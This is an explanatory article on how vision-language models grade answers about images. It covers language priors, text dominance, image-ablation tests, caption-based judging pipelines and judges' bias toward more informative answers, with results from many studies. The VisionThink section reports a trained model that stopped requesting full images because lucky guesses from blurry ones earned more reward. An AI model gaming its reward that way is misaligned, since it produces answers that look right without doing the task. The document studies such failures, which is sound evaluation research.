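# Text dominance and language priors when vision-language models grade answers

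## How a model grades an answer about an image, and how it can do so without looking

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, charts and documents, and also to grade other models' answers. A model that grades is called a judge. Using models as judges comes from text-only evaluation, where language models now do much of the grading that people used to do. When the question is about an image, the judge must also check the answer against the image, because an answer can be fluent, detailed and relevant and still describe something that isn't there. Several experiments suggest that VLM judges often decide from the text alone.

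### What the judge receives and returns

A VLM judge receives an image, a question about it, one or more answers, and a written rubric for what makes an answer good. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. The image shows a bench in a park, and the question asks for the park's name. Answer A says that the name is not visible. Answer B gives a name and falsely claims that it is on the bench. Human annotators preferred A, but the VLM judge, using the same rubric, preferred B.

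The verdict can take several forms. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for such judges, uses three: a score from 1 to 5 for a single answer, a choice between two answers with ties allowed, and a ranking of a batch of answers. It compares each with human judgments, using correlation for the scores, accuracy for the choices and edit distance for the rankings. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) keeps the same three settings. Other work uses a 10-point scale.

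In most experiments on judges, the model chooses between two answers. Each item is a preference pair: a question Q, an image I, the answer people chose and the answer they rejected. The judge is given all of this without the labels, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the chosen answer, with 50% expected from random guessing.

The rubric already favors text. Under a common wording, the judge considers accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Zou and colleagues point out that the judge needs the image only for accuracy and can assess the other four from the answers alone. Answer B, which gives a name and an inscription, does well on those four.

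The effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. In a benchmark, verdicts are averaged to rank models, so a wrong verdict on the park question slightly raises the score of a model that invents names. As a preference label, the verdict becomes training data, either for a reward model (a model trained on preference pairs to score answers) or for the answering model directly. Chen and colleagues proposed their human annotations for both uses, and a judge's verdicts can replace such annotations at far lower cost. In reinforcement learning, the verdict can also serve as the reward itself. The mistake then compounds, because training makes the model more likely to repeat what was rewarded, which in this case is inventing a name.

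### Language prior, text dominance and weak perception

The wrong verdict on the park question has at least three possible causes.

A language prior is a model's estimate of what is true or likely from text statistics alone, before it processes the image. Parks have names, and a question that asks for a name usually has one as its answer, so a reply that gives a name seems more probable than one that declines. This prior comes from training and would exist without answer B. Text dominance is a judge's tendency to rely on text in the prompt when it should rely on the image. Here, the judge treats answer B's claim that the name is on the bench as a fact about the photograph. Weak perception means that the judge cannot make out whether the bench has any lettering.

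*VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the influence of the prior from that of the text. It tests models that answer questions, not judges, and calls text dominance "text modality bias". In each of its 300 samples, the image, the text and the prior support different answers. For example, the picture shows a drone with eight propellers, the question says it has six, and an ordinary drone has four. An answer of eight means the model followed the image, six means it followed the text, and four points to the prior. Before a model is tested on a sample's conflict, it must answer correctly when picture, wording and common knowledge all agree, and it must give the common-sense answer when asked the question without a picture. Without the second check, an answer of four might be a lucky guess rather than a sign of a prior.

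All 11 open models followed the prior more often than the planted text. The prior accounted for 18.2% to 52.1% of their choices, and the text for 1.8% to 39.6%. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the share of choices that followed the text fell from 39.6% at 2 billion parameters to about 7% at 32 billion, while the share that followed the prior rose from 42.5% to 47.7% and then fell to 29.6%.

These figures probably overstate the prior somewhat. A model can pass the agreement check without looking, since the text and the prior both lead to the right option. A model that cannot count eight propellers will therefore pass, and if it then defaults to four, the benchmark counts its weak perception as a language prior. The balance between prior and text also does not carry over to judges, because an answering model in this test sees one planted claim, whereas a judge always sees candidate answers, which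 may consist almost entirely of claims about the picture.

Whether a model can see something and still not use it is a separate matter. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, studied it with captions that have a missing word. In one, "Some women are playing __ on the beach", the image shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They first measured the prior by giving the model the caption alone:

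prior score = P(text-only guess) / [P(text-only guess) + P(correct word)]

A score near 1 means that the text strongly favours the guess over the correct word. The model then answered yes/no questions with the image present: "Is soccer being played?", "Are the women playing soccer?" and "Are the women playing volleyball?" Finally, it filled in the blank.

Models sometimes completed the caption wrongly even after answering every yes/no question about the image correctly, but this was uncommon in this task. In these cases, the five models completed 92.6% to 98.3% of captions correctly when the prior score was below 0.99, and 89.9% to 95.6% when it was higher. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower with the stronger prior, though three of the groups in that comparison contain fewer than 60 cases. Many more errors occurred earlier, in the answers to the visual questions. When Gemma 3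 4B repeated its text-only mistake, it confirmed the activity actually shown 92.9% of the time but rejected the false alternative only 16.1% of the time. The model may have confused who was playing what, or it may tend to say yes, since the correct answer was always "yes" for the confirming questions and "no" for the rejecting ones.

In the park example, Zou and colleagues asked the same VLM the question directly, without candidate answers. It replied that the name could not be determined from the image, which contradicted its verdict as a judge. This is evidence against weak perception as the explanation, but not decisive evidence, because a model that cannot read small lettering might give the same reply. Testing the model on a photograph of a bench with a legible name would settle the point.

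### Datasets that a blind model could answer

The worry that a model can answer without looking at the image predates VLM judges and began with visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a free-form question about an image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that in the original VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. One reason was that people wrote the questions while looking at the image, and people rarely ask about a clock tower unless there is one.

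Goyal and colleagues responded with VQA v2. For each question, they had workers look through 24 similar images and pick one that would change the answer. The workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions. Each of the others appears twice in the dataset, with different images and different answers, so a model that reads only the question must get one of them wrong. A model trained on the old data without images scored 48.2% on the old questions and 41.4% on the balanced ones. The strongest model that received images also fell, from 60.4% to 54.2%, so it had been relying on the same regularities.

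Even after balancing, the training and test sets of VQA v2 had similar distributions of answers, so a prior learned in training still helped on the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with the VQA-CP datasets, which re-sort the questions so that the answer distributions for each question type differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer to "What color" might be "white" in training and "black" in the test. With the VQA v2 questions re-sorted this way, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 16.0% for a question-only model and from 52.0% to 25.0% for Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model of the time that does receive the image.

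Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. *MMGist* (2026) attributes it to questions whose wording leaves only one plausible answer and questions that can be answered from general knowledge. Text-only accuracy reached 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean counterpart of MMMU, is less affected. Removing its images lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4%. Some of its questions could still be answered from clues in the text, so the paper distinguishes questions that come with an image from questions that need one.

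Models rarely indicate that they are answering without an image. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models answered 1,116 science questions without the images, and only 9.2% of the 31,248 runs included an explicit statement that necessary visual evidence was missing. This is a problem for grading, because a judge's verdict reached without the image may look just like one reached with it.

### What an image ablation measures

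An image ablation removes, blanks or swaps the image and measures how much the verdicts change. The usual summary is the accuracy with the image minus the accuracy without it, which Zou and colleagues call the image reliance score. Removing, blanking and swapping the image test different things.

Removing the image tests how well a judge can match people's verdicts from the text alone. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V judge a sample of 425 pairs without images, it agreed with the human choice in 86.8% of the pairs without ties. Blanking the image tests whether the judge detects that evidence is missing, and swapping it tests whether the judge detects that the picture contradicts the answer. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, use a black image for blanking and a random, unrelated image for swapping, and they expect a reliable judge to lower its score in both cases.

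Accuracy depends on how the image is withheld. In a task on possessive words, *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) reports that GPT-4o reached 70.3% with no image, 63.3% with an empty one and 26.6% with an unrelated one. For Llama-4-Scout the order was reversed (39.1%, 42.2% and 48.4%). A model's accuracy under one of these conditions is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under the others.

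A judge can be right to keep its verdict when the image changes. If a black rectangle replaces the park photograph, answer A, which says that the name is not visible, is still true, so a judge that picked A before should pick it again.

The harder problem is that a small loss of accuracy has more than one explanation. Take 100 preference pairs and a judge that gets 90 right with the images and 88 without. All the numbers in this table are invented:

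| | The judge ignores the image | The text settles most pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that the text settles | 76 | 96 |
| Correct on these, with or without the image | 76 | 86 |
| Pairs that only the image settles | 24 | 4 |
| Correct on these without the image (guessing) | 12 | 2 |
| Correct on these with the image | 14 | 4 |
| **Total without the image** | **88** | **88** |
| **Total with the image** | **90** | **90** |

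The ablation result is two points in both columns, but for different reasons. The left column describes a bad judge, which does barely better than chance on the 24 pairs where the image matters. The right column describes a test that hardly examines vision, because the image matters for only four pairs. The judge grades all four correctly, and its ten mistakes have nothing to do with vision.

A test can tell them apart by keeping the text fixed and changing the image so that the correct verdict flips, which applies the idea behind VQA v2 to judging. The judge grades the same two answers to the park question twice, once with a picture of the bare bench and once with a picture of a bench that carries the name in answer B. A judge that uses the image changes its verdict and is right both times, while one that ignores it gives the same verdict twice and is right only once. The score is the share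 of image pairs with both verdicts correct, which is zero for a judge that ignores the image and 25% for one that guesses at random.

Sorting the existing pairs by whether a model can judge them correctly without the image is less expensive than collecting new images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 46.1% of 4,751 image questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. That test is informative for open questions but would be nearly useless for a choice between two answers, because at least one of five independent random guesses would be correct for 31 pairs in 32. Averaging several responses per item, as *MMGist* does with eight, reduces the effect of lucky guesses. Empty replies can make too few questions look answerable without the image, since a missing answer does not show that the question needed it. GPT-5.5 returned nothing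 in 78.9% of its runs without the image.

Weak perception can produce the same two-point drop in accuracy. Suppose that removing the image changes 22 verdicts, 12 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. This judge uses the image but often misreads it, so the net loss is only two. An ablation should therefore report how many verdicts changed as well as the net loss, and compare that number with the changes between repeated runs that include the image. Judges vary from run to run; over six repetitions, Chen and colleagues measured an average consistency of 0.836 for GPT-4V's pair choices.

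For the pairs that the judge still gets wrong, the remaining step is to ask it directly what, if anything, is written on the bench, since that detail decides them. If it reads the bench correctly and still prefers the invented name, it had the information but did not use it in the verdict. If it misreads the bench, a better rubric is unlikely to help, and the judge needs better vision or a sharper image.

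## Grading from a written description instead of the image

When a judge perceives images poorly, a person or another model can describe the image for it. In a caption-then-judge pipeline, the judge grades answers from this written description and never receives the image. Researchers began using this method in 2023 because GPT-4 was the strongest grader available and the version they could use accepted only text. Some training methods now compute rewards from captions in a similar way, and a variant of the pipeline gives the judge both the caption and the image.

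### The LLaVA pipeline

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA, an early open VLM, and needed a way to score its free-form answers. They had already used text-only GPT-4 to write LLaVA's training conversations from captions, and they graded the model in much the same way:

1. They paired each test image with a question and a written description, which they treated as the truth about the image.
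2. LLaVA received the image and the question and wrote an answer.
3. Text-only GPT-4 received the description and the question and wrote a reference answer.
4. GPT-4, now acting as the judge, received the question, the description and both answers. It assessed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, gave each answer a score from 1 to 10, and explained its scores.
5. The researchers reported LLaVA's score relative to the reference. If LLaVA's answer got a 6 and the reference an 8, the relative score would be 75%.

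They built two benchmarks this way. The first, LLaVA-Bench (COCO), has 90 questions about 30 photographs from the COCO dataset. Its descriptions combine COCO's short captions with bounding boxes, labeled rectangles that mark where each object is. The boxes supply some details that the captions leave out. In a photograph of people packing a car, the captions mention "a group of people" and "various luggage", while the boxes list each person, backpack and suitcase with its coordinates. Neither source would help with the license plate. The second benchmark, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), has 60 questions about 24 more varied images, including memes, paintings and sketches, and people wrote a long description of each image by hand.

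LLaVA scored 85.1% on the first benchmark and 67.3% on the second, where the earlier VLMs BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo scored 38.1% and 19.1%. These large gaps probably reflect real differences between the models. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the reference answer has an advantage. Liu and colleagues treat the reference as an approximate upper bound, but it only bounds what GPT-4 can get from the description. A model given the image may correctly report details that the description omits, and the judge can't credit them. GPT-4 also both writes the reference and judges the answers, using the same description each time.

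Repeating the grading does not expose this problem, because a detail missing from the description is missing every time and the judge can repeat the same mistake. When GPT-4 graded one set of LLaVA's answers three times, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

LLaVA's scores by question type may show the effect of grading from text. It scored higher on questions that ask for complex reasoning than on requests for a detailed description, both on the first benchmark (96.5% and 75.3%) and on the second (81.7% and 52.5%). A judge can assess much of an argument without seeing the image, but a detailed description consists of claims about the image. However, LLaVA's training data contained more than three times as many reasoning samples as detailed descriptions, so the model may simply have been better at reasoning questions.

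### What the description leaves out

One of the hand-written descriptions covers an open refrigerator in about 140 words. It lists strawberries with a bag of baby carrots on top, "a stack of sauce containers", a carton of milk, and three yogurts on a box of blueberries. It is far more detailed than an ordinary caption, but it still omits the number of sauce containers, the order of the three yogurts, and the small print on the milk carton.

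Suppose, for illustration, that the stack has three containers and the carton has a legible date, but the description omits both the number and the date. If an answer claims that there are five containers, the judge may accept the number, and even give credit for the extra detail, because nothing in the description rules it out. If another answer reports the date correctly, the judge may mark it as a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support, because the date is not in the description.

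Making the rubric stricter or more lenient only trades one error for the other. If the judge accepts every claim that the description doesn't mention, it accepts all the invented ones, and if it rejects every such claim, it penalizes the true ones. It can also judge these claims by how plausible they are, but then it relies on its language prior, which the image was supposed to correct.

In a real example, LLaVA said yes when asked whether the refrigerator contained strawberry-flavored yogurt. Liu and colleagues count this as an error, because the refrigerator holds yogurt and strawberries but no strawberry yogurt. But their own description gives the flavor of one small cup as unknown, so a judge that follows it closely would have to conclude that the answer might be right.

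The limitation can be put more generally. Write c(I) for the description of image I. The verdict of a caption-then-judge pipeline is a function of the question, the answers and c(I):

verdict = J(Q, A, B, c(I))

If two images have the same description, a judge that sees only the description must give the same verdict for both. The caption "a wooden bench in a park" fits both the bare bench and the bench with the park's name on it. The correct verdict on the two answers differs between these images, so even a perfect judge would get at least one of them wrong.

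How often a judge needs to see the image depends on the questions. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge with no image description at all, on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Whenever LLaVA and text-only GPT-4 gave different answers, GPT-4 received the question with both answers and made a final choice. Overall accuracy rose from LLaVA's 90.9% to 92.5%. On questions that come with an image, it rose from 88.0% to 89.0%, even though GPT-4 could not see the images. The researchers' explanation is that some of these questions can be answered without the image, so GPT-4 can still correct some of LLaVA's mistakes on them.

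### Image, no image and description in MLLM-as-a-Judge

By early 2024, judges could receive images, so researchers could test how much of the image a description could replace. Chen and colleagues did so in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, a benchmark whose three tasks are scoring one answer, choosing between two, and ranking several. They took 4,414 questions from 14 datasets that include photographs, charts, mathematics and web pages, and collected about 17,000 answers from a pool of six VLMs. Six of the paper's authors then labeled the answers independently, with instructions to ignore an answer's length, its position and the name of the model.

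They compared three conditions. In the first, the judge received the image. In the second, it received only the question and the answers. In the third, a detailed description by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, replaced the image. In the conditions without images, they also tested the text-only models GPT-3.5, Mixtral-8x7b and LLaMA-2-70b.

In the condition with images, the researchers used 5,883 answers for scoring, 8,256 pairs for comparison and 1,470 sets for ranking. For the other two conditions, they used a smaller sample of 612 answers, 425 pairs and 110 sets. In the table, higher correlation, higher accuracy and lower ranking distance all mean closer agreement with people.

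| Judge | Input | Scores: correlation | Pairs without ties: accuracy | Rankings: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Image (full data) | 0.490 | 77.3% | 0.361 |
| GPT-4V | No image | 0.299 | 86.8% | 0.394 |
| GPT-4V | Description | 0.435 | 87.8% | 0.400 |
| Gemini | Image (full data) | 0.304 | 61.5% | 0.432 |
| Gemini | No image | 0.108 | 75.8% | 0.470 |
| Gemini | Description | 0.120 | 78.5% | 0.472 |
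| GPT-3.5 | No image | 0.223 | 64.4% | 0.504 |
| GPT-3.5 | Description | 0.154 | 59.1% | 0.473 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | No image | 0.151 | 73.1% | 0.546 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | Description | 0.054 | 54.3% | 0.603 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | No image | 0.126 | 53.7% | 0.583 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | Description | 0.060 | 55.0% | 0.643 |

The description clearly helped GPT-4V only in the scoring task, where the model's correlation with people's scores rose from 0.299 to 0.435. With about 600 answers in each condition, a gap of that size is unlikely to be noise. Gemini's scoring barely improved.

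For choices between two answers, the description made little visible difference. GPT-4V's accuracy rose by one percentage point, less than the standard error of either figure, which is at least 1.6 points. This is likely because the judge only has to decide which answer is better. The answers came from models of very different strength, and the wording alone may show which answer is weaker. A score from 1 to 5 depends more on whether the answer is right, and the judge needs to know what is in the picture to decide that.

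The 86.8% accuracy without the image could hide a larger benefit from the description, because GPT-4V returned usable verdicts for only 355 of the 425 pairs without the image but for all 425 with the description. If the missing verdicts counted as errors and ties were spread evenly, accuracy without the image would be about 73%. The description may therefore have helped with the pairs that GPT-4V could not or would not judge without it.

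No condition with images used the same 425 pairs as the blind conditions, so how removing the image affects accuracy is unknown. Both blind conditions appear to beat the judge that received the image, and Chen and colleagues write that judging from descriptions even exceeded standard performance on pairs, but a comparison across different pairs does not support so strong a claim. Part of the gap in accuracy may come from four datasets that the researchers added late, on which GPT-4V did worse. On the ten original datasets, its accuracy with images was 80.6%, still below 86.8%.

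In their summary, Chen and colleagues say that descriptions significantly improve how well language models judge, but the results for text-only models contradict this. The correlation of 0.435 they cite is GPT-4V's. For all three text-only models, the score correlation was lower with the description than without it. Each of these drops could be due to chance, but Mixtral's accuracy on pairs also fell by 19 points, which is too much to be chance. These models were much weaker than today's, and a long description may have distracted them from the answers. The description may also have been wrong in places.

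Using GPT-4V to write the descriptions creates another problem, because the judge also graded GPT-4V's own answers. If GPT-4V misreads a chart, its description and its answer may contain the same mistake, and the description will then appear to confirm the wrong answer. Descriptions from a person, or from a model that wasn't being graded, would have avoided this.

A related experiment suggests that written intermediate steps can make judging worse even when the judge keeps the image. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V and Gemini work through the image and the instruction in three extra steps before judging. On the ten original datasets, both judges then agreed less with people. GPT-4V's score correlation fell from 0.557 to 0.299, and Gemini's accuracy on pairs without ties fell from 72.3% to 37.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in early steps that mislead the final judgment.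 The extra steps did reduce hallucinations in the judges' written reasoning on a set of difficult cases.

Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested here, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model judges from a description. The difference between scoring and choosing is still a reason to test a pipeline on scoring as well as choosing.

### Grading against a known answer

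A judge does not need a description of the image if it has the correct answer. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train a VLM by reinforcement learning on general questions about images, where exact string matching fails because a correct answer can take many forms. The VLM first receives an image at reduced resolution and can request the full version.

Yang and colleagues gave the grading to a text-only language model. It receives the answer being graded and the known correct one, decides whether the two agree, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. They left the image out to avoid biases from visual content and the limited performance of VLMs, and chose an all-or-nothing reward to reduce the effect of misjudgments. Whoever wrote the reference answer has already looked at the image, so the grader only has to compare two pieces of text. If the reference answer for the refrigerator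 is "three containers", the grader has to recognize that "there are 3 of them" means the same.

The researchers also trained a version that always receives the full-resolution image, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its score rose from 61.6 to 67.5 on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended image questions, and from 68.2 to 71.2 on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images. On RealWorldQA it stayed at 68.6. The text-based reward was therefore accurate enough to learn from, although these gains don't measure how often the grader was wrong.

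A reference answer covers only the question asked. An answer that correctly reports three containers but adds a jar of olives that isn't there still matches the reference, so the grader has no reason to withhold the reward. Requests such as "describe this photo" may have no single reference answer, so the judge has to compare descriptions again.

The grader also cannot tell whether the model got the answer from the image or guessed it. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to save computation by subtracting 0.1 from the reward for correct answers that had used the full-resolution image. The model soon stopped requesting the full image, because it sometimes guessed correctly from a blurry one, and a correct guess received a higher reward than a correct answer that used the full image.

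Their solution compares how often the model succeeds with each input:

r = correct answers from the small image / correct answers from either image

If r is below 0.2, most successes needed the full image, so a penalty of 0.1 applies to answers given without requesting it. Otherwise, the penalty applies to requests for the full image. The text grader still checks only whether each answer is correct. Evidence about whether the model looks at the image comes from varying the image, as in an image ablation.

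### Captions and images compared in 2026

Even without a reference answer, a short description of the image can be enough if the judge only has to settle a coarse question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the October 2026 study that measured how many questions models can answer without seeing the image, uses such a judge. The study trains models to decline when the image is blank or the wrong one, and the judge decides whether a model instead answered as if that image supported its answer, which the study calls a mirage.

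The judge, GPT-5.5, receives the question, the model's response, a note on whether the image was blank or unrelated, and a caption written by another model, Qwen3-VL-32B. Each caption is a single phrase of at most twelve words that names the type of image and its main subject, but leaves out any findings or legible text in the image. The judge then answers four yes/no questions: whether the response gives a substantive answer, whether it says that something is wrong with the image, whether it is about what the image shows, and whether it describes the subject of the question as if it were in the image. A fixed rule turns these answers into a verdict.

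To test the captions, the researchers ran the same judge with the images instead of captions. They compared the two sets of verdicts on 12,000 responses from one model and three modified versions of it. The verdicts agreed in 97.9% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.951.

Verdicts from captions and from images agreed 99.8% of the time for blank images and 98.3% for images from a different field, such as a document in place of an X-ray. Agreement was lowest, at 95.5%, when the wrong image came from the same field as the right one, as one would expect, because two chest X-rays can easily get the same twelve-word caption. These cases made up a third of the responses but 179 of the 255 disagreements. Grading from captions also produced more mirage verdicts, with 162 responses counted as mirages only under captions and 93 only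 under images.

The high agreement calls for caution for two reasons. The note indicated whether an image was blank or unrelated, so the judge did not have to determine that from the caption or the picture. A judge that ignores attached images would also give nearly the same verdicts in both runs, since the question, the response and the note were the same. The comparison therefore shows that the captions changed few verdicts, but not that the verdicts used the visual evidence.

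As a separate check on the caption-reading judge, two people labeled 420 responses without knowing its verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge's kappa with these labels was 0.628 after reweighting to match the full set of responses. It flagged 95.7% of the responses that people labeled mirages, but people agreed with only 60.4% of its mirage verdicts. Part of this disagreement came from different definitions of a mirage. Kappa rose to 0.837 when the human labels also counted garbled responses as mirages, as the judge's rule implies.

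The captions are probably not the main source of the remaining errors, since giving the judge the images changed so few verdicts. Another result suggests that the extra context helps. The smaller GPT-4o-mini reached a kappa of 0.468 when it judged from the response alone and 0.788 when it also had the question, the note and the caption. The two setups used different prompts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the caption alone.

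The study grades answers about the correct image with a text-only grader that compares them with reference answers, much as in VisionThink. It does not use its captions for this, and they would not be sufficient, because they leave out the findings and writing that many of the questions ask about. The researchers also did not rerun the judge with images on responses to the correct image, so the 97.9% does not cover checks of fine detail.

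### Questions that turn on fine detail

Results at reduced resolution indirectly suggest which questions depend on visual detail. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on lower-resolution images that gave it a quarter of the usual visual input. Accuracy barely changed on RealWorldQA, which asks general questions about everyday scenes (68.6% to 68.8%). It fell from 79.8% to 62.9% on ChartQA, which asks about charts, and the score on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, fell from 81.5 to 68.8.

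A small image is different from a caption, but both lose small print first, and a twelve-word caption loses far more. The type of image doesn't always predict how much the score will fall, though. DocVQA's questions are about documents, yet lowering the resolution only reduced the score from 95.1 to 94.3, perhaps because the scans were large enough to stay legible. Testing a caption-then-judge pipeline on a sample of its own questions would be safer than assuming that it works for one type of image and fails for another.

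This method is unsuitable for some datasets because their questions are designed to require the image. *To See is to Believe* (2023) prompts GPT-4V to write training questions that a person with only a text description could not answer accurately. On a dataset of such questions, a judge that works from a general description will usually lack the fact needed to grade the answer, unless it also has reference answers.

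A more specific description can help. If the describer receives the question about the sauce containers before it looks at the image, it can count them. But to check the other claims in the answers, such as the date on the milk carton, it would have to see the answers too. It would then be doing the visual part of the judge's work, and the text of the answers can influence it just as it can influence the judge. If an answer wrongly says there are five containers, a describer that tends to say yes when asked to confirm a claim will put the wrong number into the description.

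## Judges that prefer the more informative answer even when it is wrong

A judge that receives the image may still base its decision on the answers rather than the image. Zou and colleagues had VLMs judge the same pairs of answers with and without the image and found that accuracy barely changed. They attribute this to judges favoring the more informative answer, meaning the one that goes further beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. In the park example, the answer with the invented name is more informative.

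### How much accuracy the image adds

The researchers used two benchmarks, taking 7,756 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge. The other benchmark, VL-RewardBench, has 1,247 pairs from seven datasets, including questions meant to provoke hallucinations. It includes only pairs that several small VLMs had judged wrongly. The table shows each judge's accuracy in percent and its image reliance score, which is the number of points the image adds (calculated before rounding).

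| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: image | No image | Score | VL-RewardBench: image | No image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 1.0 | 61.1 | 57.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 53.7 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 2.9 | 44.8 | 42.6 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | -1.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 2.5 |
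| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | -0.1 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 1.9 |

The image added less than 3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and less than 5 on VL-RewardBench. Two judges did slightly better without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge, but with 7,756 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so the image probably neither helped nor hurt them. Some results on VL-RewardBench are below 50% because its creators selected mistakes made by small models, including smaller versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, and the larger versions tend to make the same mistakes.

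Zou and colleagues conclude from these scores that judges are "nearly blind to images". A small difference in accuracy isn't enough to show this, since the text alone may be enough to judge most pairs, or the image may change many verdicts, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Their next experiment provides better evidence.

### Pairs where the fuller answer is right and pairs where it is wrong

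The researchers gave GPT-4o each question and its two answers without the image and asked which answer was more informative, regardless of whether it was correct. They then compared its choice with the human preference. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs and the less informative one in 32%. Zou and colleagues interpret the 32% as cases where the fuller answer is wrong and correctness has to decide. The informativeness bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two groups:

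informativeness bias = accuracy when the fuller answer is right − accuracy when the fuller answer is wrong

GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where the fuller answer was right and on 26.3% of those where it was wrong, so its bias is 59.0 points. The mix of pairs in the benchmark hides much of this:

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66.4

0.50 × 85.3 + 0.50 × 26.3 = 55.8

The first result matches GPT-4o's overall accuracy, apart from rounding. The second is the accuracy it would have if each group made up half of the data, and it is not much better than guessing.

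A rule that always chose the more informative answer would score about 68%, because that answer is correct in 68% of cases. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the eight unaided judges tested, scored 67.6%. The difference is too small to matter, but the rule does at least as well as all eight judges without using the image.

Further calculation shows that GPT-4o chose the fuller answer in 85.3% of the pairs where that answer was right and in 73.7% of those where it was wrong. Being wrong therefore made the fuller answer only 11.6 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Overall, GPT-4o chose it in about 82% of the pairs, compared with 68% for people.

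The bias score doesn't measure how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, since a judge that flipped a coin would have a bias of zero. Phi-4-multimodal has a fairly low bias of 29.5 points, but it chose the fuller answer 68.6% of the time when that answer was right and 60.9% when it was wrong, a difference of only 7.7 points. It leans toward fuller answers less than GPT-4o does, but it is also worse at telling when they are wrong.

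Removing the image increased the informativeness bias of every judge in the comparison, by up to 18.6 points, so the image must have had some influence and "nearly blind" is too strong. Overall accuracy can hide this influence because gains on some pairs can offset losses on others. Suppose removing the images from MLLM-as-a-Judge raises a judge's bias by 18.6 points and lowers its overall accuracy by one point. Its accuracy must then have risen by about 5 points on the pairs where the more informative answer is right and fallen by about 14 points on the others.

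*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports a similar effect in a task about figurative and literal language, for which the images were irrelevant. Adding an image changed individual labels, but the changes largely cancelled out, and the 13 judges' average agreement with the human majority stayed almost the same. It was 54.4% with no image, 53.7% with an image that matched the right reading and 54.7% with a misleading one.

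### Informativeness and length

More informative answers are usually longer, and earlier work found that text-only judges prefer longer answers. Zou and colleagues measured this length bias in the same way, as the difference in accuracy between pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, well below their informativeness biases of 59.0 and 40.6.

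The researchers then tried to remove the effect of length. They had GPT-4o extend the shorter answer in each pair by repeating its content or using more words, without adding information, and kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than five words. This limit is tight for answers of typical length, since *Multi-Crit* (2026), another benchmark for VLM judges, reports median answer lengths of 89 words in MLLM-as-a-Judge and 99 in VL-RewardBench.

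When answer lengths were equalized, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 58.6 to 45.5 on VL-RewardBench. LLaVA-1.6-34B had the largest drop, from 60.2 to 36.7 on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Length explains at most part of the preference, because a bias of between 26 and 45.5 points remained across four judges and both benchmarks.

The remaining bias may still be overestimated, because padding makes an answer worse. The less informative answer is usually the shorter one, so it is usually the one GPT-4o padded. A judge that penalizes repetition would choose the fuller answer more often, whether or not it was right, and this would count as informativeness bias.

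Zou and colleagues go further and call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias. Their control doesn't test that claim, because it holds length constant and varies informativeness. The reverse test would hold information constant and vary length, for instance by having a judge compare each padded answer with its original.

### Judges that know the answer

Judges sometimes choose the wrong answer even when they can answer the question themselves. In one example, the question asks what is written at the top of the left page of an open book shown in the image. The correct answer gives only the title, "Traditions and Foods of the Orthodox Catholic Church". The wrong answer is much longer. It describes both pages, places the title on the right page, and says that a photograph's caption is at the top of the left one.

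GPT-4o chose the long answer and said that the image showed the title on the right page. When the researchers asked it the question directly, it correctly read the title at the top of the left page. This is a clear case of text dominance, since the judge's description of the image matched the false claim in the answer rather than its own reading.

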